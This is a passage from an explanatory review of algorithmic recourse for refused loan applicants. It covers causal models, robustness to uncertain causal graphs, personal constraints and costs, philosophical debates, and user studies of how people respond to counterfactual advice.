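They then used German credit data with four features. In their causal graph, gender and age affect the size of the loan, which in turn affects the repayment period. They estimated the equations by linear regression. The model classified one 32-year-old man's loan of $1,938 over 24 months as risky. The nearest counterfactual was the same loan at the age of 38. The causal method instead recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. This cost 42% less. Across 50 refused applicants,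 the earlier approach's actions cost on average 39% more than the causal method's with a logistic regression model and 65% more with a decision tree.

Waiting one year is clearly easier than waiting six, but the exact percentages are a weak measure of effort. They depend on the assumed causal model, and nobody checked whether applicants would find the lower-cost actions easier. The cost also still depends on how widely each feature varies among other people, so a causal model can correct the size of the raise an applicant needs but not the estimate of how hard a raise is to get. Borrowing $800 less also doesn't help an applicant who needs the full $1,938.

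### Changing jobs or waiting for a raise

The lender's features also may not correspond to anything a person can do. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that someone who needs a higher income could look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours. People already know that repaying a loan reduces their number of loans, but they may not know what would change many other features.

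Their main illustration is a graph of income against length of employment, with a line separating approval from refusal. An explanation moves the applicant straight along one axis, by raising income or lengthening employment. But each of the two actions in the graph changes both features. Taking a better-paid job raises income but shortens length of employment, which leaves the applicant on the refused side. Waiting for a raise increases both, so the applicant gets the loan with a smaller increase in income than in the explanation.

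The invented lender gives the same result. Suppose that a new job resets tenure to zero, and that the current employer raises pay by $2,000 a year:

| Action | Income | Savings | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,670 raise in the same job | $54,670 | $14,670 | 2 | 70 |
| New job paying $8,000 more | $56,000 | $15,200 | 0 | 63.6 |
| New job paying $10,000 more | $58,000 | $16,000 | 0 | 66 |
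| New job paying $13,330 more | $61,330 | $17,330 | 0 | 70 |
| 15 more months in the same job | $50,500 | $13,000 | 3.25 | 70 |

A new job that pays $10,000 more adds 12 points through income and savings but removes 8 through lost tenure, so the applicant gains only 4 and the lender refuses again. To be approved, the applicant would need a new job that pays about $13,330 more than the current one. The $8,000 increase originally advised is therefore more than the applicant needs from a raise but far less than they need from a new job. They also need to stay only 15 more months, rather than the advised two years, because their pay and savings grow in the meantime.

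The best action may depend on when the applicant needs the money. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who could qualify for credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the job for six more months. If getting the raise takes six months of gruelling work, they may as well wait. If they need credit now and can move to a better-paid job immediately, income is the more useful feature to mention.

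A structural causal model doesn't solve this problem by itself. An intervention that sets income to 56 could represent either a raise or a new job, but only a new job resets tenure, so the model has to change both features to represent one. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that one action can change several features at once and leave such actions to later work. Someone would have to list the actions available to applicants and what each one changes, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify all of this in advance.

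### What if the causal model is wrong?

The main objection to this approach is that people rarely know the true causal model. Most of the more than 50 papers in the survey by Karimi and colleagues generate counterfactual explanations, not recommended actions. One reason is that recommending an action requires knowing how the features affect one another, which observational data alone can't establish.

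Karimi and colleagues accept the objection but reply that it applies to every method that recommends actions. A method that ignores causal links also makes a causal assumption, namely that features don't affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without effort.

This is a fair reply, but a wrong causal model can still be worse than none. Suppose good health helps people both earn more and save more. Income and savings will then rise together partly because of health, and an analyst who doesn't know this may estimate that each extra $1,000 of income adds $400 to savings when it adds $200. An applicant who gets the recommended $6,670 raise would score only 69.3, and the lender would refuse them again. The $8,000 raise from the nearest counterfactual would have worked, because ignoring the link between income and savings happened to leave a margin for error. An applicant who changes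 jobs for $8,000 more has no such margin, because the 8 points lost through tenure far outweigh what the extra savings add.

More data can't remove the problem entirely. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that if the features a person acts on affect other features, a method can't in general guarantee recourse without the true equations. Their proof uses two models that produce identical data, even in randomised experiments. In certain circumstances, a feature equals a hidden number in one model and K minus that number in the other. The hidden number is equally likely to take any value between 0 and K, so the feature has the same distribution in both models. But for someone whose hidden number is 0, the feature would be 0 after a particular action in the first model and K in the second. If the lender approves only high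 values, the action fails in the first model and works in the second, and no experiment could show which model is right.

### Advice that allows for error

Karimi and colleagues respond by looking for actions that are likely, but not guaranteed, to succeed. For the loan applicant, a raise of about $7,300 would be enough whether each extra $1,000 of income adds $200 or $400 to savings. That is more than the $6,670 raise but less than the original $8,000.

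Their first method assumes that the background factors add to the equations and follow a normal distribution. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that averages over many curves that could fit the data, so it predicts a range of results for each action. If $h$ is the model's score between 0 and 1, with approval from 0.5, the method looks for the cheapest action for which

$$\mathbb{E}[h] \;\ge\; 0.5 + \gamma\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[h]}.$$

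The left side is the average predicted score, and the square root is its standard deviation. A larger γ makes the advice more cautious. For example, if γ is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the average score must be at least 0.7.

The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who match the applicant on every feature the action can't affect. For a raise, these are people with the same tenure. But the method doesn't account for the applicant's own background factor. If similar applicants typically save more than this one, it will overestimate this applicant's savings and may recommend too small a raise.

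The researchers tested both methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features, for whom they knew the true equations. They compared them with two simpler methods that estimate a single set of equations and treat it as correct. Each cell below gives the share of recommendations that worked, followed by their average cost as a percentage of the features' ranges:

| Method | Linear classifier | Neural network | Random forest |
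|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% / 15.8 | 100% / 11.0 | 100% / 15.2 |
| Single estimate, linear regression | 19% / 15.4 | 80% / 11.0 | 94% / 15.6 |
| Single estimate, kernel regression | 41% / 15.6 | 87% / 11.1 | 92% / 15.1 |
| Gaussian process | 100% / 18.0 | 100% / 11.7 | 100% / 16.3 |
| Average over similar people | 94% / 23.7 | 95% / 12.0 | 100% / 17.9 |

With the linear classifier, the single estimates recommended actions that took about as much effort as the best ones but mostly failed. A likely reason is that the action requiring the least effort only just reaches the boundary, so a small error in the equations leaves the person short of it. The Gaussian process avoided this by recommending actions that took about 14% more effort than necessary. Averaging over similar people led to actions that took even more effort, but in a smaller test where background factors didn't simply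 add to the equations, it succeeded every time, compared with 95% of the time for the Gaussian process.

The choice between the two methods also depends on whether a person's background factors will stay the same. The loan applicant's shortfall of $7,200 might come from a high rent that will continue or from a medical bill that won't recur. Karimi and colleagues suggest that predictions for the individual suit the first case, and averages over similar people may suit the second. Plecko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, object more generally that existing approaches treat the person as fixed, although conditions may have changed by the time the person reapplies.

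### Learning the equations with neural networks

Newer methods use neural networks to learn the equations. *CARMA* (Majumdar and Valera, 2024) uses a causal normalizing flow, a network that works in both directions. It estimates the background factors from a person's features, which is the first of the three steps, and turns background factors back into features, which is the third. The network learns from ordinary data and a causal graph that an expert supplies.

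CARMA also makes the search faster. With ten features to act on, there are 1,023 possible combinations, and earlier methods had to search them separately for each person. Majumdar and Valera train one network to choose which features to change and another to choose the new values, so a lender can give advice as soon as it refuses someone. They report that the recommendations come close to those of a method with perfect causal knowledge. Budde and colleagues build on CARMA by requiring the resulting profile to be plausible, which CARMA doesn't check.

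### When several graphs fit the data

CARMA and both probabilistic methods need the correct causal graph, but several graphs can fit the same data equally well. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant with savings and debts. The data can't show whether having savings reduces debt or having debt prevents saving. The lowest-cost action under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt costs slightly more but works under either graph.

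The first method looks for the lowest-cost action that works under every candidate graph, but sometimes none exists. Suppose an applicant can act only on income, and the lender looks only at savings. A raise helps if income affects savings, but not if savings affect income. The second method therefore accepts an action that works under a chosen share of the graphs.

In a test of both methods on 1,000 simulated people, with 20 features and 20 candidate graphs, the strict method found advice for 341 people, and it worked for 251 of them. When the advice had to work under only 80% of the graphs, the second method found it for 436 people, but it worked for only 184. All 436 recommendations had passed a fresh check against the estimated equations. The looser rule allowed an action to fail under up to four graphs, and one of those could be the true graph.

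The strict rule also has a drawback, because it can leave most applicants without advice. In a simulated loan problem with four candidate graphs, it produced advice for 93.7% of applicants if they could increase their savings directly, but for only 20.0% if they couldn't. In both cases, nearly all the advice worked.

Each approach replaces some of the assumptions behind the nearest counterfactual with others:

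| Approach | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual as advice | Features don't affect one another, or people can hold them still for free |
| Cheapest action in a known causal model | The graph and equations are correct, and no hidden factor affects several features |
| Gaussian process | The graph is correct, no hidden factor affects several features, and background factors are additive and normally distributed |
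| Average over similar people | The graph is correct, no hidden factor affects several features, and the average is a good guide to this person |
| CARMA with a causal flow | The graph is correct and has no loops, no hidden factor affects several features, and the equations are smooth and reversible |
| Advice that works under several graphs | The true graph is among the candidates, no hidden factor affects several features, and the estimated equations are accurate |

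Some new work still assumes a known causal model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) also considers how an action affects the underlying outcome, such as whether the person repays, but leaves uncertainty about the graph to future research. Li and colleagues note that they could measure true success only on simulated or partly simulated data, because measuring it requires the equations that generated the data. For real applicants, the only direct test is whether the advice works when they follow it.

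## The case for constraints and costs set by each person

A causal model can predict that a $6,670 raise would get the loan applicant approved, but not how hard it would be for this applicant to get that raise. The lender's other records don't show this either, so two people with the same figures on file get the same advice unless someone asks about their circumstances.

Proponents of personal recourse want each applicant to say which features they can change and how hard each change would be. The method then searches for the easiest change based on those answers, which may be much farther from the applicant's current features than the nearest counterfactual.

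### Why the data can't set the exchange rate

Barocas and colleagues argue that a lender can't use its own data to work out the right exchange rate between features. A lender that scales features by their spread might treat another year in the job as equal to $5,000 of annual income, while a competitor with different training data might put it at $10,000. The two could then give the same person different advice, just as the invented lender's advice changed when it opened a branch in a richer city.

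They see this as a case of the "framing trap", in which designers try to solve a problem using only properties of the model, although the answer depends on the world outside it. They think a change should be measured by how much money, effort or time it takes the person to make. A change that is large on the lender's scale may still be the best one to recommend if it requires little of the applicant.

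The costs of following a recommendation differ from person to person and depend on parts of life unrelated to the loan. An applicant advised to stay longer with their employer might have to give up a planned move to a job with better health insurance. Another might choose to pursue a higher income even if a different change took less effort, because the money would help with much more than credit.

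### The autonomy paradox

To take all this into account, a lender would need to know whether the applicant is ill, has a new baby, looks after an elderly relative or is saving to go back to school. Without this information, the lender has to guess what is best for the applicant, but getting it means intruding on the applicant's private life. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because explanations are supposed to give people back some control over their lives, and both guessing and intruding take some away.

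They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. If lenders read social media to tailor their advice, for example, people might change or hide their friendships to help their credit.

People can share private information without giving up control over their lives. They tell lawyers their secrets and let them make important decisions, and few would call that a loss of autonomy. But a lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interest, and a lender doesn't. A lender that chooses which counterfactual to disclose could pick one that leads to a high-interest loan because that loan is the most profitable. The borrower might never learn that other changes would have earned a lower rate. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar legal duty for institutions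 that explain their decisions.

Asking applicants for their limits is less intrusive than investigating them, since an applicant can rule out staying longer in their job without giving a reason. However, Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can put all their constraints into words. They also warn that if a tool lets people test enough changes, somebody could use the answers to reconstruct the model, so companies may not want to offer such a tool.

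### Turning answers into costs

Few people could say how many dollars of income a year in their job is worth to them. It is easier to say which of two changes would be harder. Rawal and Lakkaraju use such comparisons to estimate costs in *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020), with the help of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that turns pairwise comparisons into scores. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) explains the appeal with an example. Everybody may know that opening a new credit card is easier than paying off a debt, but not how much easier. If $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the costs of two actions, the model assumes that

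$$\Pr(i \text{ is judged harder than } j) = \frac{e^{c_i}}{e^{c_i} + e^{c_j}}.$$

Suppose people judge a raise harder to get than extra savings in three comparisons out of four. The two costs then differ by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. With more actions, a program estimates the costs that best fit all the answers.

The formula determines only the differences between costs, because adding the same number to all of them changes no probability. It therefore can't show by itself that getting a raise is twice as hard as saving. Another problem is that if everyone gives the same answer, the best-fitting difference is infinite. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) deals with this by assuming in advance that moderate scores are more likely than extreme ones. If researchers pool many people's answers, the costs describe the group, so someone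 with unusual circumstances still gets advice meant for others.

In *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024), Rawal and Lakkaraju ask people which of several complete recommendations would be easier to carry out, rather than asking them to compare features in the abstract, which can be an odd task. They then infer the cost of changing each feature from those choices. This worked in simulations, but they haven't proved that it always will.

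De Toni and colleagues apply the idea to one person at a time in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*. In their method, PEAR, the person answers questions about possible plans, and the method uses the answers to update its estimate of that person's costs and search again. With a handful of questions, it did substantially better on validity and cost than methods that use no questions. But they didn't test PEAR on real users. They explain that a realistic test is hard to set up because participants would need to feel that a machine had made an unfair decision about their lives.

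### The loan applicant's own costs

GAM Coach, the tool by Wang and colleagues, lets people state their limits and costs directly. It first shows an applicant five generic plans. The applicant can then set an acceptable range for any feature, cap the number of features that may change, and rate how hard each feature is to change. The tool multiplies each feature's distance by a number that depends on the rating. A neutral rating leaves the distance as it is. Rating a feature "hard" doubles its distance and "very hard" makes it ten times as large, while "easy" halves it and "very easy" cuts it to a tenth. If the applicant rates a feature "impossible" to change, the tool leaves it out of the search. It then produces five new plans, and the applicant can repeat this as often as they like.

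The same approach changes the advice for the invented lender's applicant. Suppose this applicant's employer is cutting staff, which makes both a raise and two more years in the job unusually hard to get. The applicant has also just moved in with relatives and pays no rent, so saving is no harder than its distance suggests. Weights of 3 for income, 1 for savings and 3 for tenure describe this situation. A second applicant has the same three figures on file but starts a better-paid position next month, so their weights are 0.1, 1 and 1. Ignoring knock-on effects between features, the costs are:

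| Change | Distance | First applicant's cost | Second applicant's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by $8,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Savings up by $16,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tenure up by 2 years | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The first applicant should save $16,000, even though that is the farthest of the three options. The second should wait for the raise. Two more years in the job is the nearest option for both applicants, but each has an easier one.

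These results depend on how ratings are converted to numbers. If the first applicant had used GAM Coach and rated tenure as "hard", its cost would have been 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, the same as for savings. So whoever set "hard" to 2 has some influence over the advice.

The weights also multiply a distance that still depends on other applicants' data. Asking about a specific change, such as an $8,000 raise, would avoid this problem better than asking about income in general.

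### What people did with GAM Coach

Wang and colleagues recruited 50 American crowdworkers to try GAM Coach and analysed the results for the 41 who answered at least half of a short quiz correctly. Each participant chose one of 500 loan applicant profiles that a model trained on real lending data had refused, pretended to be that applicant, and used the tool until they found at least one plan that satisfied them.

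Of the 41 participants, 33 chose plans that reflected preferences they had entered, and 8 chose generic plans. A typical participant went through three rounds, or about 15 plans, and the search took under nine minutes on average.

The participants disagreed about which changes were easy. For 6 of the 63 plans they chose, they rated changing the size of the loan "very easy", and for 9 they rated it "impossible". No single weight for that feature could have suited both groups. One participant rejected a plan that required more income, explaining, "My income is fixed."

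But the study also partly supports the preference for small changes. The chosen plans changed only about two features on average, and participants often said they liked a plan because it required little of them. One refused to cut the loan by more than 30%. Others chose plans that would help them anyway, such as using less of their available credit. Those choices fit the argument by Barocas and colleagues that effects on the rest of a person's life matter.

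The comparison between 33 and 8 is weaker evidence than it looks. The study had no control group, and participants were only playing applicants, so they didn't have to carry out the plans they chose. The generic plans always came first, so anyone who wanted to see more plans before deciding was likely to choose a later one. Budde and colleagues cite research showing that having a say can by itself make a decision seem fairer, so people may have liked the later plans partly because they had helped to shape them.

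First answers may not be reliable either. Among participants who set an acceptable range for a feature, 88% immediately adjusted it, compared with 28% of those who gave difficulty ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that people need a few attempts to learn how their settings affect the plans. Some kinds of question may also be easier than others. According to Budde and colleagues, an experiment by Koh, Kim and Jo (2024) found that people became less frustrated when they could rule out changes or set ranges, while ranking features by priority took more mental effort.

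### Limits and preferences

Budde and colleagues examine how recourse changes overall when a method respects each person's answers. They distinguish hard constraints, which specify what a person can't change at all, from soft constraints, which specify how difficult the possible changes are. For instance, a person might be able to raise their income easily, but by no more than 10%, and their savings by 50%, but only with great difficulty.

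In the notation used earlier, the problem for person $u$ becomes

$$\min_a\ \sum_i w_{u,i}\,\mathrm{cost}_i(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x(a)) \neq h(x), \quad a \in \mathcal{F}_u \subseteq \mathcal{F}, \quad x(a) \in \mathcal{P}.$$

The set $\mathcal{F}_u$ contains the actions open to this person, all of which the general rules in $\mathcal{F}$ must also allow. The weight $w_{u,i}$ measures how hard it is for them to change feature $i$. As before, $x(a)$ includes the action's knock-on effects.

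They propose asking people before the search begins. People could sort features into possible and impossible, rank the possible ones, or give each a difficulty score. Unlike the repeated rounds of GAM Coach, this prevents the method from ever showing a plan that the person has already ruled out. To turn a rank or score $s$ into a weight, they use a formula that simplifies to

$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min})\Big(\frac{s-1}{s_{\max}-1}\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

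With four ranked features and weights from 1 to 7, setting α to 1 gives weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7. An α of 2 gives about 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7, so the second choice counts as almost as easy as the first. The designer therefore still decides how far apart the weights are, even though people provide the order.

The program iCARMA is a personalised version of CARMA that blocks changes to features a person has ruled out, applies the person's weights, and penalises implausible results. It is trained on randomly generated preferences, so it can respond to new people without being retrained.

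### How many people lose recourse

Budde and colleagues tested iCARMA on two datasets. One was an artificial loan dataset modelled on German credit records, with known equations and four features that people could generally change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The other contained real credit records from Give Me Some Credit. Neither dataset records what the people in it could do, so the researchers simulated their preferences.

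On the loan data, they also ran an exact solver that knew the true equations and tried a grid of possible actions for each person. It accepted an action only if the new profile was at least as common in the data as the old one. iCARMA was merely penalised for breaking that rule. The table shows what happened when each simulated person could change only some of the four features, chosen at random:

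| Usable features | Exact solver: validity | Exact solver: average distance | iCARMA: validity | iCARMA: plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The exact solver found recourse for almost everyone when all four features were available, for about half with two, and for fewer than a quarter with one. iCARMA kept finding changes that would get people approved, but more of those changes led to unusual profiles as the number of available features fell.

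Success also depended on which features people could use. The exact solver succeeded for 25.9% of people when the one usable feature tended to be income or loan amount, which affect other features in this dataset, and for 16.6% when that feature tended to be savings or loan duration.

The average distance barely reflects any of this, because it covers only people for whom the solver found a valid action. It rose by about a third between four usable features and two, and then stopped rising, even as the share of people with recourse fell from 53.9% to 22.0%. Suppose four people have routes to approval with distances of 1, 2, 3 and 6, for an average of 3. Personal limits then lengthen the first two routes to 2 and 4 and leave the other two people with no route. The average is still 3, although half the group has lost recourse and the other half has to do twice as much.

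Another test by Budde and colleagues shows that the people missing from the average tend to have longer routes. Dropping the plausibility rule for people with one usable feature raised validity from 22.0% to 87.6% and the average distance from 0.077 to 0.135. Removing a rule can't make anybody's shortest route longer, so the increase must come from people for whom the solver had previously found no route. Their routes must average at least 0.15, about twice the original figure.

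When a random number of features became unusable, iCARMA's validity on the Give Me Some Credit data fell from 88.0% to 75.3%, but its average distance also fell, from 0.579 to 0.549. Someone who compared the two results by distance alone would conclude that recourse had become slightly easier.

The test without the plausibility rule also shows that personal limits weren't the only reason for the loss. With two usable features, 99.4% of people had some route to approval without the rule, compared with 53.9% with it. The rule is strict, because a person with a very typical profile must end up with one that is at least as typical. A looser rule would have left more people with recourse. But even without the rule, about one in eight people with a single usable feature had no route to approval.

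Soft constraints had milder effects. When people ranked all four features but ruled none out, the exact solver's validity stayed at 95.9%, since a ranking doesn't remove any options. iCARMA recommended changes to people's least preferred features in 2.9% of cases when its weights rose steadily with rank, down from 85.2% when it didn't use the rankings. But the share of plausible results fell from 88.6% to 53.2%, a large drop, though Budde and colleagues describe the trade-off as milder.

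The exact solver still gave 44.3% of people at least one change that they ranked among the hardest. This is acceptable if those changes are hard but possible. If people used the lowest rank for something they can't do at all, the advice is useless to them, and an audit would wrongly count them as having recourse. A method therefore needs each person to state separately which changes are impossible and which are hard.

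### Unequal limits

The limits on what people can change may also differ between social groups. Budde and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which everyone could change exactly two features. A "privileged" group could usually change income and savings, while the others could usually change only the amount and duration of the loan. The researchers assigned each person a race at random, and race had no effect on any feature or on the lender's decision. They then put 90% of white people and 5% of non-white people in the privileged group.

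The recommendations differed by race in both distance and plausibility, even though race had no effect on anything the lender recorded. Women already faced longer routes than men before the researchers added personal limits, which widened the gap. Non-white women were among the worst affected. The gap between men and women widened further when the researchers gave the privileged limits to the top quarter of earners instead.

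The researchers built the unequal limits into the simulation, so it can't show how common such differences are among real applicants. But it shows that fairness auditors could miss these differences entirely if they assumed that everybody can change the same features.

### Who should have to change?

These technical choices reflect a moral disagreement about what recourse is for. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue that recourse is valuable for more than reversing one decision. A person may need a loan to buy a car, the car to take a better job, and the job to support a family. Someone who can count on being able to reverse a refusal, even if circumstances change, can make long-term plans like this one. But they worry that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often but "have the least bandwidth" to act on it, because they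 have less time, energy, money and social support. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want lenders to avoid giving advice that is too burdensome.

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, are more cautious about holding advice back. They base their view on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which measures how well off people are by what they are really free to do and be. Two people with the same resources can have different freedoms. Someone with depression, for example, may need more support than someone without it to be equally motivated. Disability, discrimination and climate can have similar effects. On this view, a recommendation gives people recourse only if they are really able to carry it out, and distance, sparsity and plausibility are all imperfect ways of estimating whether they can.

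This is why they object to withholding advice that is hard to follow. A lender rarely knows enough to judge what is too hard for someone, and people who never hear about an option may conclude that they couldn't manage it. Saving another $16,000 was the easiest option for the applicant who had stopped paying rent, though a lender might well think it absurd to suggest this to someone who earns $48,000.

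The same reasoning raises a problem for methods that take people's stated limits at face value. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien point out that people can be wrong about what they are able to do, or can rule something out because of social pressure. A woman might reject advice to get more education because her community would disapprove. A program that treated her answer as a hard constraint would never suggest education. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien recommend instead offering a set of options that vary in how long they take and how much money or other resources they need. They accept that too many options can overwhelm people, and leave the right number to user studies.

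Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, question whether advice should come first. They imagine a fire that spreads quickly through an apartment building because the developer used flammable materials in breach of safety rules. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and installed several fountains. The tenants could act on this explanation next time, but it shifts attention from the landlord's responsibility to their own.

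A lender can do the same thing less obviously. In another of their examples, a bank refuses a 65-year-old mainly because the applicant is close to retirement. In the nearest counterfactual, the applicant is five to ten years younger. The bank could instead advise the applicant to cut debt by $50,000 and earn $20,000 more a year. The applicant could in principle do this, but the advice hides the main reason for the refusal and makes the outcome look like the applicant's responsibility. As with the law student's change of race, the nearest counterfactual is useless as advice but would help the applicant challenge the decision.

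Personalising the advice doesn't remove this objection, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think it could make matters worse. A single decision can have thousands of counterfactuals, and a company that can search them for one that suits a particular person can also search for one that hides bias. They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers keep analysing their data in different ways until a result looks statistically significant. As a safeguard, they want designers to register their methods and assumptions in advance and stick to them, even if this produces explanations that people don't like. They don't oppose giving advice, but say that a lender should always also explain the main reasons for its decision.

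Their objection applies most clearly when the lender chooses which counterfactual to give. If applicants state their limits before the search, the lender has less freedom to pick a convenient answer, though it still controls the weights and the distance measure. Personal limits can also return some responsibility to the lender, because nobody can reasonably blame an applicant for failing to follow advice when a search within the applicant's real limits finds nothing.

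Budde and colleagues suggest that governments or other institutions could then share the burden, so that people with few options of their own would still have a way to get approved. This would require public money and political support. It could also make people's answers less reliable. Applicants who lie about their limits now only get worse advice, but some would have a reason to exaggerate if severe limits brought outside help.

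## Do people prefer and act on closer recommendations?

The case for the nearest counterfactual rests on the claim that people find smaller changes easier and so are more likely to make them. Researchers have rarely checked this. According to *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods tested them with users, and only 7% compared different methods with users.

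Several responses could count as preferring closer advice. Suppose the loan applicant learns that two more years in the job would have led to approval. They might accept that this explains the refusal, like the explanation, learn from it how the lender decides, or stay in the job for two years. A person can do any of these without the others, and each experiment so far has measured only some of them.

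### Refusing 362 people a car loan

The most direct test is in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* by Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024). They point out that in earlier experiments, including one by Kirfel and Liefgreen (2021), people judged advice unrelated to their own circumstances. They wanted participants to judge advice about their own lives.

The participants were 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan, had no other loans and earned less than 10 million yen a year. Each imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income and filled in a profile with 16 features, such as education, position at work, years of service, hours of teleworking and whether they used LinkedIn. Two weeks later, everyone received a refusal and five recommendations.

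Each recommendation showed the participant's profile next to an "ideal" one, taken from 4,057 profiles that the researchers had collected. For each participant, they picked one of the profiles that changed the fewest features, one with the smallest total change, and three at random. They calculated total change by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and adding up the results. For example, teleworking hours had seven levels, so moving up one level counted as 1/6, or about 0.17.

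Participants rated whether each recommendation was a reasonable explanation for the refusal, which the researchers call accepting it. They also rated whether they would carry it out. Both ratings used seven-point scales. The researchers dropped 72 of the 1,810 sets of ratings because they involved at least one feature the participant couldn't change, and analysed the other 1,738.

Acceptance had no detectable relation to either measure of distance, the number of features changed (p = 1.00) or the total change (p = 0.35). Willingness to act depended on both (p < 0.001 for each). It was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off.

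Tominaga and colleagues' conclusion that these findings cast doubt on the basic assumption of recourse research seems too strong. The argument from effort is about what people will do, and participants were most willing to make the smallest changes, as the researchers acknowledge. *Designing User-Centric Metrics* later exaggerates the negative result further. It says participants rated close and sparse counterfactuals poorly, but they were no less likely to accept them than distant ones, and more willing to act on them.

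Participants' comments also fit the argument from effort. One person, whose recommendation was to take an English test, wrote, "I think I can tackle it right now." Another, who had been in their job for less than a year and only had to reach the next level, one to three years, wrote, "All I have to do is wait a little." By contrast, a participant with 11 changes to make, including moving to Tokyo and working abroad, complained that it would take too much time and money.

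The argument doesn't predict the flat part of the curve, where adding more changes doesn't put people off any further. Most people may already rule out a plan with eight changes, so a plan with twelve is no worse. Tominaga and colleagues suggest that methods set a firm upper limit on distance, which would exclude such plans.

### "That's it?"

Even if small changes are easy, they weren't more convincing, because some participants didn't believe them. One person's ideal profile differed only in having two to four hours of teleworking a day instead of up to two. They commented, "Almost same", and gave the recommendation the lowest possible rating as an explanation. Another asked, "That's it?" when the only change was from junior college to university.

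Any rule with a cut-off can produce this reaction. If someone scored 69.9 with the invented lender, a $100 raise would be enough to get the loan. The raise might be easy to get, but earning $100 too little sounds like an absurd reason to refuse anyone. The closer the counterfactual, the more the approved profile resembles the refused one, and the harder it is to see why the lender treated them differently.

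Large differences had the opposite effect on some participants. One, an ordinary employee, received a profile with ten changes, including becoming company president, and gave it the highest possible rating as an explanation because "The career is too different." Another wrote, "Because I realize how much I'm not enough." Tominaga and colleagues think such participants blamed the refusal on their own shortcomings.

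However, the design of the experiment may have caused much of the disbelief. The imaginary lender refused any loan worth more than a quarter of the applicant's income. Every participant had asked for a third of their income, so the lender refused them all. The people behind the ideal profiles earned at least a third more than the participant, but the researchers left income off the list of features. If they had included it, every recommendation would have involved a higher income, and they couldn't have tested recommendations that changed only one other feature.

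As a result, none of the 16 features affected the decision directly. A participant who doubted that more teleworking would get them the loan was right, but becoming president of a company might well raise someone's income by a third. Participants may have been judging sensibly which changes would matter to a lender, rather than reacting to the size of the change. The experiment can't show whether they would have been just as sceptical about a small change in income, which lenders obviously care about.

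The results also show that people can accept an explanation for bad reasons. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warned that a lender could pick a counterfactual that makes a refusal look like the applicant's responsibility. Some participants took responsibility for the refusal without the lender doing this, even though they could have got a loan by asking for less. A high acceptance rating is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good.

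### What the distance left out

The experiment tested one measure of distance, which was a poor measure of effort. Any change to a yes-or-no feature counted as 1, as did a change across the whole range of a feature with many levels. Starting to use LinkedIn therefore counted as much as rising from ordinary employee to president, and six times as much as moving up one level of teleworking.

This may help explain why willingness levelled off. Two recommendations with the same total could differ greatly in difficulty, and one with a higher total could be less demanding. A distance measure that better reflected effort might have predicted willingness over a wider range. The statistical analysis also showed that participants differed in how they responded, and Tominaga and colleagues recommend adapting the measure to each person.

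Whichever measure is used, the ratings only record intentions. Participants received 100 yen, less than a dollar, and none had to work longer hours or study for a degree, so it was easy to say they would. One said they would work longer hours "in a heartbeat". If people overestimate how readily they would make small changes, the peak at short distances would be lower in practice, but it would be higher if they overestimate their readiness to make large changes more.

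### Choosing between two recommendations

People may find it easier to choose between two recommendations than to rate each one. In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, 20 crowdworkers looked at 20 refused loan applications and picked the more acceptable of two recommendations for each.

The researchers measured distance in two ways. One was ordinary L1 distance, scaled by each feature's range. The other weighted each change by how hard the researchers thought that feature was to change. They included a pair of recommendations only if one was closer by the first distance and the other was closer by the second. Participants chose the recommendation that was closer by the ordinary distance in 63.81% of cases, and the one that changed fewer features in about 69%.

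At least among these 20 people, proximity and sparsity both predicted choices somewhat better than guessing, which would be right half the time, although the researchers present these figures as a failure of both measures. The researchers' own weights did worse, matching participants' choices in only 36.29% of cases. For these pairs, ignoring differences in difficulty worked better than relying on outsiders' ideas about them. The figures might be quite different for pairs on which the two distances agree.

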